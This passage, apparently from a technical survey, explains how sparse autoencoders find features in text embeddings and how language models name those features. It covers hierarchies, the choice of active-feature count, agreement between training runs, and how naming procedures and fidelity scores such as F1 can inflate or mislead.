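A typical family had five to seven features. In astrophysics, parent features activated with their children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children activated with one another, as expected in a hierarchy. In machine learning, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's features. Depending on the dictionary, only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that did well on this test. The worst families seemed to be mostly accidental groupings.

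*Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) also reports feature splitting and feature families in text embeddings, but it is a workshop paper by the same four researchers, so it is not independent confirmation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg provide some independent confirmation, having found 114,762 parent-child pairs in one dictionary of 131,072 features, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

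These methods look for a hierarchy after training, whereas Matryoshka SAEs build one in during training. In one version, the first 32 features might have to reconstruct the embedding on their own, then the first 256, and then the whole dictionary. The first 32 can't rely on narrower features, so they should stay broad. Another version instead varies k, the number of active features, so that the few strongest activations must give a usable reconstruction before the weaker ones refine it.

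Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE, including both Matryoshka versions. They linked features by how often one was active when another was, then checked for several properties a hierarchy should have. For example, a child should be more specific than its parent, and the parent should be active whenever the child is.

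Ordinary TopK SAEs captured hierarchies of meaning fairly well. About a third of their features fitted into a hierarchy, with children more specific than their parents and similar to one another. But when a parent was active, its children often weren't. Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested k produced many features below the second level, and specificity differed clearly only between its first two levels. The version with nested dictionary sizes learned mostly broad features. An SAE whose hierarchy had a shape fixed in advance produced parents and children that were active together, as intended, but the children were no more specific than their parents.

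Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which a parent feature and its child are both active, but the parent activates more weakly when the child activates more strongly. This could affect naming, which relies on the contrast between strong and weak activations. A review that clearly complains about cocktail prices might activate the general price feature only weakly, and so be treated as an example that lacks the concept.

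All of these comparisons used image encodings. The results were similar for three image encoders, so the researchers attribute the problems to how SAEs are trained rather than to the encodings. Similar problems are therefore plausible for text embeddings, but this would still need to be tested.

### Too few or too many active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that k has a correct value and that a wrong one damages the learned features. Researchers often treat the choice of k as only a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

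For example, suppose rude staff has the direction (1, 0) and long waits have (0, 1). A third of the reviews mention only rude staff, a third only long waits, and a third both. With k = 1, a dictionary with exactly these two directions rebuilds the first two kinds of review perfectly but has a loss of 1 on the third, because it has to leave out one complaint. If the directions tilt towards each other, to (0.92, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.92), the three losses become about 0.15, 0.15 and 0.29, which add up to 0.59. Training therefore favours the tilted dictionary, even though each of its features mixes two complaints. With k = 2, the original dictionary has no loss and the tilted one does, so training no longer favours mixing.

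Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in simulated data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only 5 active features (k = 5), the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features, but every feature it learned was a mixture of true ones. At k = 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its features were still correct. Starting with k too high and lowering it during training worked well, while starting too low left many features permanently wrong.

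Features also mix properties that seldom occur together. For example, a feature for French poetry might contain a negative Harry Potter component, because texts about one are rarely about the other.

Nobody knows the correct k for real data, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. Features that mix the same properties point in similar directions, so the average similarity between feature directions should be lowest near the correct k. In two language models, this similarity rose steeply when k fell below about 200 active features per token. SAEs with k near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. The check is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one, because the similarity can stay almost flat over a wide range. A single k can also be too high for some features and too low for others.

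Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test text embeddings, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a partial check. They first used k = 32 for their smaller dictionaries and k = 128 for their largest. When they raised k to 128 for the smaller ones, the general feature for "a" no longer lost and regained its inputs as the dictionary grew, so the gaps in that case came mainly from too low a k.

The values of k in HypotheSAEs, between 4 and 32, may be too low, since a Wikipedia article surely has more than four properties worth describing. Choosing k by predictive accuracy may not reveal the problem, because a feature that mixes rude staff with long waits would still predict low ratings well. In Park and colleagues' odd-one-out test, features were easier to recognise with k = 32 than with k = 128, but a broad or mixed feature can be easy to recognise from a few texts and still be a poor guide to which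 single property a text has.

### Whether two runs agree

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same language-model activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

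With 32,768 features on a small model, Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42% of their features. With 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each run appeared in none of the others. The rarest features were the least likely to recur. Runs shared a smaller fraction of their features with larger dictionaries or higher k, and a larger fraction with longer training.

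Features that appeared in only one run were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses some concepts that another run would find, and a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the corpus lacks it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the data rather than a complete list of its true features. In support, they cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that a second SAE, trained on the features of a first, can break them down into more specific ones.

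Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that SAE training runs shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs had smaller dictionaries and used the older sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the penalty gives more stable features. HypotheSAEs uses TopK, which reduces agreement between runs, but also a small dictionary and a low k, which increase it. The net effect is hard to predict from results on language models.

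Peng, Kleinberg and Garg measured how stable the features of text embeddings are across dictionary sizes and training data. About 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, a standard way to choose new axes.

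They didn't run a test that changed only the seed, but dictionaries of different sizes start from different random weights, so the features that persisted probably don't depend much on the starting point. The 70% isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the matching used only decoder directions and a larger dictionary offers more candidates for a match.

Features with similar directions can also have different names. O'Neill and colleagues compared their astrophysics and machine learning dictionaries and found ten pairs of features with nearly identical directions but little overlap in meaning. One pair was "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". Perhaps both features respond to the idea of parts within a larger structure, but got different names because each corpus only had examples from its own field.

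### What the dictionary leaves out

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. A feature lowers the loss only on texts that activate it. If 20 Yelp reviews describe an allergic reaction, a feature for them would lower the total loss by about a three-hundredth as much as an average feature, which is active on up to 6,250 reviews. (This assumes the same saving per review.)

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a mathematical version of this argument. They assume that every embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, which they call atomic features. Let p be the share of texts in which a given atomic feature occurs, and let T be the sum of these shares for all atomic features beyond the M most common. They prove that a well-trained SAE with a suitable k recovers the feature whenever

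```
p ≥ C × T
```

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on M. Suppose 1,000 atomic features are left over and each occurs in 0.001% of texts, so that T is 1%. If C were 2, the theorem would guarantee every feature that occurs in at least 2% of texts. A larger M lowers T and extends the guarantee to rarer features. This is a cautious bound, and SAEs in the researchers' simulations recovered many more features than it promises. It also fails when two properties always occur together, since the data then offer no way to tell them apart.

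When a small dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, it may also lack one for any broader concept that covers it. Only the largest of O'Neill and colleagues' astrophysics dictionaries had a feature for Lyman break galaxies, which are very distant. Its nearest match in the smaller dictionaries was a feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star. The researchers suspect that the two matched only because their abbreviations, LBG and LBV, look alike. The smaller dictionaries had no feature for any related broader concept, so a vocabulary built from them would not cover the subject even in general terms.

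Other concepts are missing because the embedding doesn't encode them. Correctness is a likely example. Suppose one review says two $20 dishes and a $5 drink came to $45, and another says they came to $55. The reviews describe the same thing in almost the same words, so their embeddings should be very similar, even though only the first total is correct.

How much an embedding reflects correctness, or any other property, depends on the model and the texts. Researchers can check this before training an SAE by labelling some texts for the property and fitting a regression that predicts the labels from the embeddings. If the regression fails on new texts despite plenty of labelled examples, changing M, k or the random seed is unlikely to produce a feature that tracks the property. If the regression succeeds but no feature tracks the property, the SAE lost the information, and a larger dictionary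 or another run may recover it.

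## Writing a name for a feature

Training an SAE produces features without names, so a language model has to name each one by comparing example texts. The name therefore depends on the feature, which texts the language model compares, and how many attempts it makes.

The approach comes from research on the internal workings of language models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues gave a language model a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation, and asked what the active ones had in common. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that naming 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline using the open model Llama 3.1, or about a tenth of a cent per feature.

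### The procedure

Movva and colleagues name a feature in four steps:

1. They rank the texts on which the feature is active by activation. They draw ten at random from the top tenth and ten from the bottom tenth, and cut each text to 256 words.
2. They show GPT-4o both lists and ask for one property that the first list has and the second lacks.
3. They repeat this with new random draws until they have three candidate names.
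4. GPT-4o-mini judges whether each candidate fits each of 200 texts, half strongly active and half weakly active. They keep the candidate whose judgements best match the activations, as measured by F1.

Under the prompt's rules, a name should describe a concrete property and be as specific as possible while still applying to every text in the first list. For example, if those texts all mention Golden or Labrador retrievers, the name should be "mentions retriever dogs", not "mentions dogs" or "mentions Golden retrievers". The prompt also gives three sample names, such as "contains multiple single-digit numbers", which users can replace to get names in a different format. Concrete names are easier to check against new texts, but requiring them may make it harder to name a feature for something like sarcasm.

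A namer has less information with text embeddings than with a language model's internal activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* marks the tokens on which a feature is active and tells the namer to also consider the words before them. A text embedding, by contrast, produces only one activation per feature for the whole text. In the noodle review, that activation doesn't show whether the feature responded to the noodles, the mother or the shouting. The namer can only work this out by comparing reviews, so the choice of reviews matters a great deal.

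When texts come in pairs, a model can name a feature by comparing the texts within each pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?* gives GPT-5 five pairs of responses with large activations and asks what most clearly distinguishes the two responses.

### How the examples shape the name

Suppose feature 417, the invented feature for rude staff, is active on 6,000 reviews. In each of the ten reviews with the highest activations, a waiter shouts at a customer. The rest of the top tenth also includes insults and threats, while the bottom tenth is mostly about slow or forgetful waiters.

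A model that sees only the ten reviews that activate the feature most strongly will probably suggest "mentions a waiter shouting", which is too narrow. Drawing the ten reviews from the whole top 10% makes that name less likely, because some of them don't mention shouting.

The contrast texts keep the name from being too broad. If they are random reviews, mostly about food, "complains about the staff" separates the two lists well. That name fails if they come from the bottom tenth, because reviews about slow waiters also complain about the staff. The model then needs a more specific name, such as "mentions rude or aggressive staff".

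Movva and colleagues compared their method with the more common choice of the highest-activating texts and random ones. Average F1 did not differ significantly, but the common choice gave more specific names, with higher precision and lower recall. The narrow top examples therefore seem to have affected the names more than the easy contrasts did, but the comparison changed both lists at once, so it doesn't show the effect of easy contrasts alone. They preferred their own method because the more specific names could be too narrow to predict the outcome well, although their published code uses the common one by default for simplicity.

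Even the top tenth can be too narrow. On Wikipedia articles, it led to names like "articles about Napoleon" for features that were active on European leaders more generally. This is probably because the Wikipedia dictionaries had only 32 or 64 features, so each feature covered a broad range of texts and its strongest examples came from one part of that range. Movva and colleagues therefore drew the strong examples from the top fifth for Wikipedia and headlines, and from the top half for congressional bills. They kept the top tenth for Yelp reviews and congressional speeches.

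Weak contrasts from the bottom tenth may include clear examples of the concept if soft absorption occurs in text embeddings as it does in image encodings. The namer will then look for a name that excludes those examples. The prompt makes this worse by describing the contrast texts as not activating the feature at all.

Another option is to choose contrasts that resemble the strong examples but don't activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma et al., 2025) used such sentences to test names, because existing names tended to be too broad. For feature 417, a close contrast might be a review about a loud but friendly waiter. That work was on language models' internal activations, but similar texts are easy to find with text embeddings, which are designed for that purpose.

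### What changes to the procedure do

Movva and colleagues also varied the other parts of the procedure. For each variant, they named the top 100 features on Yelp and compared the F1 scores with those from the standard procedure.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on average F1 |
|---|---|
| One candidate name instead of three | −0.04 |
| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
| One list sorted by activation, with the values shown | −0.06 |
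| 10 example texts instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 example texts instead of 20 | No effect |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | −0.03, not significant |
| Less or more randomness in the model's output | −0.01, not significant |

The sorted list, which resembles the 2023 format, did worst, even though it contains more information than two separate lists. This may be because the model has to infer where the strong examples end.

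Extra candidates help because names for the same feature vary a lot in score. When Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 Yelp features, the median F1 was 0.79 for a feature's best name and 0.53 for its worst. Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates. The next section covers what F1 measures here and whether names with higher F1 predict ratings better.

Checking the candidates is the expensive part. It takes 12,000 annotations for 20 features, with three candidates per feature and 200 texts per candidate. On congressional speeches, a full run cost $1.29, compared with $0.15 when the researchers generated one name per feature and used it unchecked. The unchecked names produced 14 significant hypotheses out of 20, instead of 15, and predicted the speaker's party equally well. This was one run on one dataset, but it suggests a small gain in F1 may make little difference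 to the final hypotheses.

Prompting the model to reason step by step sometimes produced no name. O'Neill and colleagues had used such a prompt, which has the model gradually narrow down a concept that all the strong examples share. Movva and colleagues suggest that models built for reasoning might benefit more from such prompts. The F1 comparisons all come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o and one corpus of restaurant reviews, so they may not hold for current models or other kinds of text.

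### Choosing how broad a name should be

F1 can't determine how broad a name should be. A narrow name with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has the same F1, 0.72, as a broad name with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The narrow name misses many of the texts that activate the feature, and the broad one includes many that don't. Which error matters more depends on what the name is for.

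A health inspector choosing which restaurants to visit needs the name "mentions food poisoning", because a broader name would match too many complaints about cold food. Someone describing the whole corpus to a newcomer may prefer "complains about the food". If the goal is to predict ratings, a very narrow name may fit too few reviews to explain much of the variation.

Movva and colleagues describe choosing the sampling range as a judgement call, like choosing the minimum cluster size in a topic model. For Wikipedia, they chose the range that made names about as specific as the dataset's existing topic labels. This was reasonable for testing whether the method could recover those topics, but it also gave the method some help, since the labels influenced how specific its names would be. Someone exploring an unlabelled corpus would have no such labels to guide the choice.

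One sampling range is unlikely to suit every feature in a dictionary. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary of 12,288 features learned from sentence embeddings, including one for the punk band the Ramones and another for severe damage from storms and other events. A sampling range that keeps the damage feature's name from narrowing to a single hurricane might broaden the Ramones feature's name to "mentions rock bands".

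*What's In My Human Feedback?* treats names as only a starting point, because a short description rarely captures everything about how a feature's activation varies. It recommends also reading texts with a range of activations. For feature 417, a user would find the texts that mention slow waiters at the bottom of the range, and could then decide whether the concept should include them.

### Agents that test and revise names

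The standard procedure generates candidate names and picks the best. Several newer systems also use a candidate's mistakes to write a better name. Tests of the agents and trained naming models described below used features of language models' internal activations, not of text embeddings.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests and revises feature names. For each name, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the name is right, and 12 closely matched texts that shouldn't. It runs the texts through the model and scores the name on seven measures, including F1. It then looks at where the name did worst, proposes revisions and tests those too. If several names with different meanings score about equally well, it reports all of them and flags the feature as having more than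 one meaning.

One feature's original name was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French, and all four revised names mentioned that. The original name described the subject of the example texts but not their language. A similar mistake could easily happen with text embeddings, which also reflect both subject and language. Another feature had competing names about computer code and medical research, and the agent flagged the feature instead of choosing a name.

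The overall results are less convincing. A revised name ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent ran up to four rounds of revision, so four or more revised names could compete with one original. If five names were equally good, one of the four revised names would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A fairer test would compare the revised names with the best of five independent first attempts, since Movva and colleagues found that extra attempts alone raise F1.

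The same loop could work on text embeddings. An agent could write a review in which a waiter is slow but polite, embed it, and check whether feature 417 activates. Invented reviews could separate properties that usually occur together in real ones. But they would have to resemble the corpus, because the SAE learned its features from real reviews.

Other agents vary this approach. *SAGE* (2025) is an earlier one, and *From Input to Output* (2026) describes one that saves successful revisions as reusable skills for naming later features. The latter paper also studies how a feature changes the language model's output, which has no direct equivalent for text embeddings because an embedding model doesn't generate text.

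### Models trained to name features

Another approach is to train a model to name a feature from its direction, without example texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this using features of Llama 3.1 8B that already had names. They inserted each feature's direction into the naming model as if it were a word and trained the model to output the existing name.

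For 1,550 new features, a judge model rated how similar the new names were to the existing ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features. Copying the name of the most similar training feature scored 59, and an untrained model scored 40. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the directions into its own space, and 74 when the researchers trained the conversion beforehand. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also generates names from a feature's direction.

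A model trained to imitate existing names can learn their mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding feedback based on feature activations. After similar initial training, its namer generates several names for each feature. Another model writes texts that fit each name, and the name's score is the highest activation that any of those texts produces. Further training then makes high-scoring names more likely than plausible names that score lower. The researchers did two rounds of this generation, scoring and training.

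This corrected some names that were much too broad. One feature had been named for web development and programming instructions, but a text written to fit that name did not activate it at all. The new name was for the programming language Dart, and a text written to fit it activated the feature strongly. GPT-5 had named another feature for verbs ending in "-s", but that feature responded to film titles containing the word "Hates".

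On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained namer scored 46% on a measure of how well texts written from a feature's name activate that feature. Names by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%, names by GPT-5 scored 39%, and the default names on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features, scored 21%. The trained namer was also less likely to give similar names to unrelated features, which would make a concept vocabulary less repetitive.

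However, the training score doesn't penalise names that are too narrow. If a feature is active on European leaders, a text about Napoleon will activate it strongly, so "articles about Napoleon" would get an excellent score. During training, one name changed from naval ships in general to the building, commissioning and fate of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy. Texts written from the final name always triggered the feature, but this doesn't show whether the feature is also active on other ships. Finding out would require checking whether the name fits the texts that activate the feature.

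Using trained namers on text embeddings poses practical problems. The directions belong to the embedding model's space, so the namer would have to learn a conversion. Li and colleagues also trained on tens of thousands of named features, while the Yelp dictionary has only 1,024. A large reusable dictionary, such as Girrbach and Akata's with 49,152 features, would be a better place to start. For a small dictionary used once, prompting a general model with examples is much simpler.

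### Naming features together

All of these methods name features one at a time, which can hide how features relate to each other. *DECODE* (2026) gives an example from a study in which people inspected pairs of features. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". Another, whose name accurately referred to "state", was active only on that word. A participant had to compare the two to see that the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". This looks like feature absorption, and the first feature's examples alone give a namer no reason to mention the exception.

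Naming related features as a group can also produce a more useful concept. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with transcripts of a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a strategy game based on negotiation. They used an existing SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on the internal activations of a different language model. A language model named each candidate feature and rated from 1 to 5 how much it helped explain the player's behaviour. The researchers dropped features rated below 3, and a language model grouped the rest by similar contexts and behaviours. One group was about adopting the persona of Napoleon or another emperor, with royal titles. In their tests, grouped features gave more useful hypotheses than single ones.

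This grouping relies on the individual names, so a wrong name can put a feature in the wrong group. O'Neill and colleagues' feature families avoid some of this risk because they are based on which features are active together. But features may be active together by coincidence, and a shared name can hide differences between them. If one name covered both rude staff and long waits, for example, it would not show which one a reviewer complained about.

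## How well a name fits its feature, and how names go wrong

A language model will suggest a name for almost any list of examples, even when they have little in common. Researchers check a name by comparing it with the feature's activations on other texts, and the resulting score depends heavily on which texts they choose.

### Fidelity as a two-by-two table

Measuring fidelity requires checking, for each text, whether the feature is active and whether the text fits the name. Suppose feature 417, the invented feature for rude staff, is active on 300 of 10,000 held-out reviews. The table compares two possible names for it, "mentions a waiter shouting" and "complains about the staff".

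| | Fits "a waiter shouting" | Doesn't fit | Fits "complains about the staff" | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 210 | 285 | 15 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 9,690 | 615 | 9,085 |

"Mentions a waiter shouting" is too narrow. The feature is active on 90 of the 100 reviews that fit the name, so precision is 0.90, but the name fits only 90 of the 300 reviews that activate the feature, so recall is 0.30. "Complains about the staff" is too broad. It fits 285 of the 300 reviews that activate the feature, so recall is 0.95, but it also fits 615 reviews that don't, so precision is 0.32. The two names have similar F1 scores, 0.45 and 0.48. A better name, "mentions rude or aggressive staff", might fit 255 of the reviews that activate the feature and 55 that don't, for an F1 of 0.84.

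The percentage of reviews on which a name and its feature agree would be a misleading measure, because most reviews neither fit the name nor activate the feature. The shouting name agrees with its feature on 98% of reviews, but a name that fits no reviews would agree on 97%. Precision, recall and F1 avoid this problem by leaving out reviews that do neither.

In their theory, Movva and colleagues measure fidelity by whichever of precision and recall is lower:

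```
δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts not fitting the name,

share of texts with the feature inactive)
```

A lower δ means higher fidelity. Most concepts and features are rare, so the denominator is close to 1. In the example, δ is 0.72 for the shouting name, 0.75 for the staff name and 0.18 for the better name. δ limits how much predictiveness can change when a name replaces its feature (see the next section).

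### Three kinds of score

HypotheSAEs computes F1 on 100 strongly activating texts and 100 weakly activating ones, counting the weak texts as negatives although the feature is active on them too. The score therefore measures how well a name separates strong activations from weak ones. Suppose "complains about the staff" fits 95 of the strong reviews and 80 of the weak ones, which are mostly about slow waiters. Its precision is 95/175 = 0.54 and its F1 is 0.69. The reviews about slow waiters lower the score, but the 615 inactive reviews that fit the name don't affect it, because the test includes no inactive texts.

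*What's In My Human Feedback?* measures fidelity as the correlation between a feature's activations and a model's annotations. Its features describe differences between paired responses, so their activations can be positive or negative. For each of 300 pairs, the annotating model outputs +1 if the first response fits the name better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. The pairs are sampled at random from all those with a nonzero activation, so they include many middling cases that HypotheSAEs skips. Average fidelity over seven datasets was 0.33. That isn't comparable with an F1 of 0.79, because the task is harder and an annotation with three possible values can't match a continuous activation exactly.

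The third approach is to use a feature's name to predict its activations on unseen texts, including texts where it is inactive. O'Neill and colleagues did this with six abstracts per feature. A more detailed version for language models predicts the activation on every token. When Li and colleagues applied it to existing names for features of Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and true activations had an average correlation of only 0.43. Names from their trained models scored up to 0.46, slightly more than the names those models had learned from. A public name can therefore summarize a feature fairly well and still leave most of the variation in its activation unexplained.

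Some naming systems instead check whether texts written to fit a name activate the feature. This test needs a control, because a neuron that is active on nearly every text would otherwise pass with any name. In *SAE-Audit*, a system for predicting the outcomes of clinical trials, Shen (2026) found that single neurons and random directions were active on 36% to 66% of passages written for another feature's name, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features. Shen therefore measured whether activations were higher on passages written for the feature's own name than on passages written for the others.

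### How the choice of texts inflates a score

Suppose a researcher tests "complains about the staff" on 100 active and 100 inactive reviews chosen at random. The name fits 95 of the active reviews and about 6 of the inactive ones. Precision rises from 0.32 to 0.94, and F1 rises from 0.48 to 0.95.

The balanced sample is one reason. Inactive reviews outnumber active ones by 32 to 1 in the corpus but are only half of the sample, so each false match counts for far too little. The researcher could correct this by giving the inactive reviews more weight, but an estimate based on six false matches would be imprecise, and a rarer feature would need a much larger sample.

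The other reason is that random inactive reviews are easy negatives. Most are about food or prices, so even a vague name about staff excludes them. The narrow name fits 30 of the 100 active reviews and none of the inactive ones, so its F1 is 0.46, almost its true value. A test with random negatives therefore favours names that are too broad.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits the 2025 NeurIPS paper *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* with formalising this as a recall bias. That paper uses similar sentences that don't activate the feature as counterexamples, which count against a name that fits them. For feature 417, a search for similar reviews would find ones about slow and forgetful waiters. If "complains about the staff" fitted 60 of 100 such reviews, its precision would drop to 0.61.

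A counterexample doesn't prove that the name is wrong. If a feature named "mentions rude or aggressive staff" is inactive on a review in which a waiter insults a customer, the name is reasonable and the feature has missed a case. A name that excluded that review would fit the feature better but describe a less useful concept.

A different shortcut, taking the active examples only from the strongest activations, favors narrow names. If a waiter shouts in all of those examples, "mentions a waiter shouting" will have recall close to 1. Shen's experiment shows how large this effect can be.

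### Shen's standard and harder tests

Shen used an existing SAE for the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. One language model used passages from trial protocols about who may take part to name 11,082 features. A second model received each name with 12 new passages, 6 of which activated the feature, and picked the passages that fitted the name.

The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two lists of yes/no answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. A name needed 0.7 to pass, which allows one error, or two of the same kind. Only 1,772 names (16%) passed. About 230 would have passed if the second model had guessed on every passage. That estimate accounts for keeping the better of two candidate names for each feature.

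This test is also balanced. The typical feature was active on 1.2% of passages but on half of the test passages. On the invented restaurant reviews, "complains about the staff" would score 0.89 in the balanced sample and pass easily, but it scores 0.53 on all 10,000 reviews.

Shen then compared SAE features more carefully with single neurons of the language model and with random, untrained directions. For each type, a regression selected features that predicted an outcome. A model named them again, using separate protocols for writing the names, choosing between them and scoring them. Each final test had 10 active and 10 inactive passages. The standard test took the active passages from the strongest activations, while the harder test drew them evenly from weak to strong. The two outcomes were whether a trial was completed and how many people took part, and the table shows the share of names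 that scored at least 0.7 for each.

| What the names describe | Completion, standard | Completion, harder | Sample size, standard | Sample size, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% | 38% | 16% |
| Single neurons | 25% | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Many names that passed the standard test failed the harder one, which suggests that they described only the strong end of their feature's range. SAE features did better than the alternatives throughout, but their advantage over neurons in the harder test could be due to chance, since there were only 28 neurons.

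The comparison also favoured the SAE, because the regression chose SAE features only from those whose names had passed the first test, but chose neurons and random directions without that filter. This makes the 46% less impressive, since all these SAE features had already had a name that passed, and fewer than half passed again when Shen used fresh texts for each step. Part of the drop is probably due to selection. In the first test, the same 12 passages were used both to choose the better of two names and to score it, so some names passed by luck.

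### Why significance is a low bar

*What's In My Human Feedback?* keeps a feature if the correlation between its name and its activation is statistically significant after a correction for testing 32 features. Passing this test means the relationship is unlikely to be pure chance, but the name may still describe the feature poorly. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a name with that correlation accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the feature's activation. With 3,000 pairs, about 0.06 would be enough.

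Comparisons in the same paper show how much the filter lets through. On average, 19.6 of 32 SAE features passed. But when the researchers replaced them with the 32 raw embedding dimensions that varied most, which people normally can't interpret, 12.7 passed too. With principal component analysis, only 4.9 passed. The SAE clearly gave better names than either alternative, and the average correlations (0.33 against 0.20 for raw dimensions and 0.13 for principal components) show this more directly than the pass rates do.

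The filter is still useful for removing worthless names. A researcher who plans to rely on a particular name should check its correlation, and preferably also its precision and recall on a realistic mix of texts.

### Does a better name make a better hypothesis?

Movva and colleagues tested whether names that fit their features better also predict star ratings better. They had generated ten names for each of 20 Yelp features, and they compared the best name for each feature (median F1 0.79) with the worst (0.53). GPT-4o-mini annotated all 10,000 held-out reviews with both sets of names. A regression of star ratings on these annotations had an R-squared of 0.76 for the best names and 0.61 for the worst. For 17 of the 20 features, the better-fitting name was also the better predictor on its own.

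One feature's best name, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", had an R-squared of 0.10. Its worst name, about the restaurant or its management trying to respond to a problem or complaint, had an R-squared of 0.003, so a researcher with only that name would have dropped a real finding. The two names probably overlap, since a customer who disputes a bill often describes what the manager did about it. But a manager's response can be good or bad, so mentioning one does little to predict the rating.

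The experiment compares extremes, and few users would pick the worst of ten names. The standard procedure, with three candidates per feature, also reached an R-squared of 0.76 on Yelp, so using ten candidates instead of three did not visibly improve the result. In the congressional speeches, unchecked names predicted party just as well as checked ones. Checking seems to help mainly by catching the occasional bad name.

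The exact score used to choose names may matter less. Movva and colleagues also tried choosing names by the R-squared between annotations and activations, on 100 top-activating texts and 100 random ones. The resulting hypotheses were not significantly more or less predictive. For 3 of the 20 features, the name with the higher F1 didn't predict ratings better. This can happen because a name can fit its feature poorly and still describe something customers care about.

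### One name for many features

All of these scores test one feature at a time, so they can't show when several features have the same name, which McCann calls descriptive collision. He examined 722 features, from two language models, that experts had named by hand. The features had only 235 different names, and 82% of them shared a name with at least one other feature. The most common name, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features.

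McCann expresses the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information, and the names provide 6.65 on average. The missing 2.85 bits mean that a reader who knows only the name typically has about seven features to choose from.

The shared names were often accurate but too short, at three words on average. For example, the experts' notes on the features named "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing and particular positions in a sentence. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes with qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", which are lost when only the name is kept.

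These figures probably overstate the problem for text embeddings. The 101 "plural nouns" features came from 18 layers of two models, and similar features can occur in many layers, whereas an SAE on text embeddings has a single dictionary. The collection also has an unusual number of features about singular and plural. But McCann counted only identical names, not paraphrases. In Shen's single dictionary, about 15% of the names that passed were near-duplicates. Two of the ten most influential concepts for predicting whether a trial would be completed were "mentions specific drug names or drug classes" and "mentions specific drug names or drug combinations". Smaller dictionaries seem to have less duplication. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, with 32 features per dictionary, 18.0 of the 19.6 features that passed the filter were distinct in meaning.

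Suppose feature 417 and a feature for forgetful waiters are both named "complains about the staff". Annotating reviews for both gives the same answers twice, so the vocabulary has one fewer concept than it seems to, and the difference between the features goes unnoticed. McCann proposes a test that would catch this. A language model gets one review that activates only feature 417 and one that activates only the other feature, and picks the one that better fits feature 417's name. It would be right half the time with the shared name, but should nearly always be right with "mentions rude or aggressive staff". The final score averages such comparisons over the features that are most often active on the same texts.

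McCann hasn't run this test, which he estimates would take about 32 times as many model calls as an ordinary score. He also suggests dividing a name's score by the number of features that share it, which would take fewer calls. But this would also penalise accurate names for features that are true duplicates, and a trivial rewording would avoid the penalty.

### Features that miss texts fitting their name

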